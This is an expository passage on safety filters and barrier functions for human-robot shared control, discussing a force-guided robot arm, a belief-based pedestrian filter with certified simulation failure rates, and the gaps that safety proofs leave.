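A safety filter can replace a person's joystick command, but not the force they apply by pushing on the robot. *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy* (He, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where a person guides a robot arm by pushing on it. Its proof needs only one fact about the person, the greatest force they will apply.

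For a series of arm positions, He and colleagues compute a safe region of positions and speeds and a controller that keeps the arm inside it. The barrier function and its controller form a barrier pair. As long as the person's force stays within the limit, the controller brings the arm back to a small core of the region, whichever way the person pushes. Overlapping regions form a chain to each goal. In their example, the core is 15% as wide as the region, and the centre of the next region lies 80% of the way to the edge. If the two regions have the same shape, the next core fits inside the current region, and the arm can move safely from one region to the next.

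The robot infers the goal from the direction of the person's pushes, using Bayes' rule and noisy rationality, and follows the chain that leads there. Because all the chains avoid the obstacles, a wrong guess can take the arm to the wrong goal but not into an obstacle.

He and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with an operator who used a keyboard to apply a force of 1 newton, about the weight of 100 grams. A real person could easily push harder, and the proof would not apply then. Engineers could repeat the calculation with a higher limit, but the motors might not be strong enough to resist that much force.

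The people around the device are also outside the filter's control. If a filter allows for everything a pedestrian could possibly do, a car may hardly be able to move. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studies a filter that becomes less cautious as the car learns about the pedestrian. The state z includes the car's belief as well as everyone's position, and the value function becomes

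V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u_car of min over u_ped in U(z) of V(next z) }.

The inner minimum assumes that the pedestrian will take the worst action in the set U(z), which leaves out actions that belong only to hypotheses the car considers improbable. In Hu's example, someone crossing the road may be on foot, moving along the road at up to 2 m/s, or on a Segway, at up to 8 m/s. Once the probability of a Segway falls below 20%, the filter stops allowing for the higher speed.

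In 1,000 simulated encounters with a pedestrian trained to cause accidents, the car with this filter stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that did not use beliefs, the car stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%. The lower safety rate is surprising because the second filter allows for more pedestrian actions, which in theory should make it safer. However, both filters were neural approximations, and the car may also have started some encounters in positions from which it couldn't guarantee safety against every possible action.

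With an exact value function, the belief-based filter guarantees safety only if the pedestrian's real action is always in U(z). The simulated pedestrian learned to exploit this by moving in ways that kept the car uncertain. Hu therefore measured how often the combination of filter and inference fails. There were 438 failures in 20,000 simulated encounters, which certifies a safety level of 97.34%, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the certificate is wrong. The inference failed in 475 encounters, and 338 of these (71%) ended unsafely, compared with about 0.5% of the encounters in which the inference was correct.

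Hu then trained a classifier to recognise starting situations in which the inference was likely to fail, and excluded them. Another 20,000 encounters produced 107 failures, and the certified level rose to 99.21%. The inference had failed in 101 of the 107. The classifier excluded about 5% of situations. In these, the car has to use a more cautious filter or hand control to the driver, who would then receive it when the inference is most likely to fail.

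The certificate applies to encounters like those in the simulation, with the same simulated pedestrian. It also assumes that the filter doesn't change how the encounters unfold. Hu expects that less aggressive pedestrians would not cause more failures, but this is not a worst-case guarantee. The method makes the car less cautious by reintroducing a model of a person, which may be wrong.

### What the proof leaves out

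Even an exact filter depends on an accurate model of the device. Suppose a wet floor halves the wheelchair's braking to 0.5 m/s². The last-moment filter still starts braking only half a metre from the stairs, so the chair reaches the top step at 0.7 m/s. The smooth filter in the example never commands more than 0.43 m/s² of braking, so the chair could still follow its commands, but only by luck, because the proof doesn't cover a wet floor. The proof also assumes that the sensors have detected the stairs.

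In some tasks, no action is free of risk. In the five-state example, both actions in s1 can lead to the bad state, and both actions in s0 can lead to s1. The winning region contains neither state, so a shield that forbids every risk would allow no action at the start. Probabilistic model checking can still find a strategy that keeps the risk below 0.21. Engineers need such a limit when they can't eliminate a danger. Checking it for the person and machine together may again require assumptions about the person.

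Planning for the worst case can also stop the person from doing what they set out to do. Oh and colleagues treated the other racing car as an ordinary part of the simulated environment, and accepted that they could not guarantee there would be no collisions. If they had treated it as an adversary, it could have swerved into the driver at any time, and the filter would never have permitted overtaking. A wheelchair filter that assumed every bystander might step in front of the chair would have the same problem in a busy corridor.

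Finally, a filter prevents only the harms that the engineer has specified. If a tired user's weak sip registers as a strong one, the chair will reverse as long as the space behind it is clear. The filter will also let the assistance take the user safely into the wrong room. Preventing such mistakes requires information about what the user wants.

Engineers can add other harms to the specification, but some depend on the person's condition. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) uses a barrier function to keep an operator's workload within limits. This filter restricts the machine's assistance but not the operator's commands. It sets the limit by simulating how the same operator and device would behave without assistance, so it still needs a model of the person. It can always satisfy the limit by switching the assistance off, but that would not help a wheelchair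 user rolling towards a staircase.
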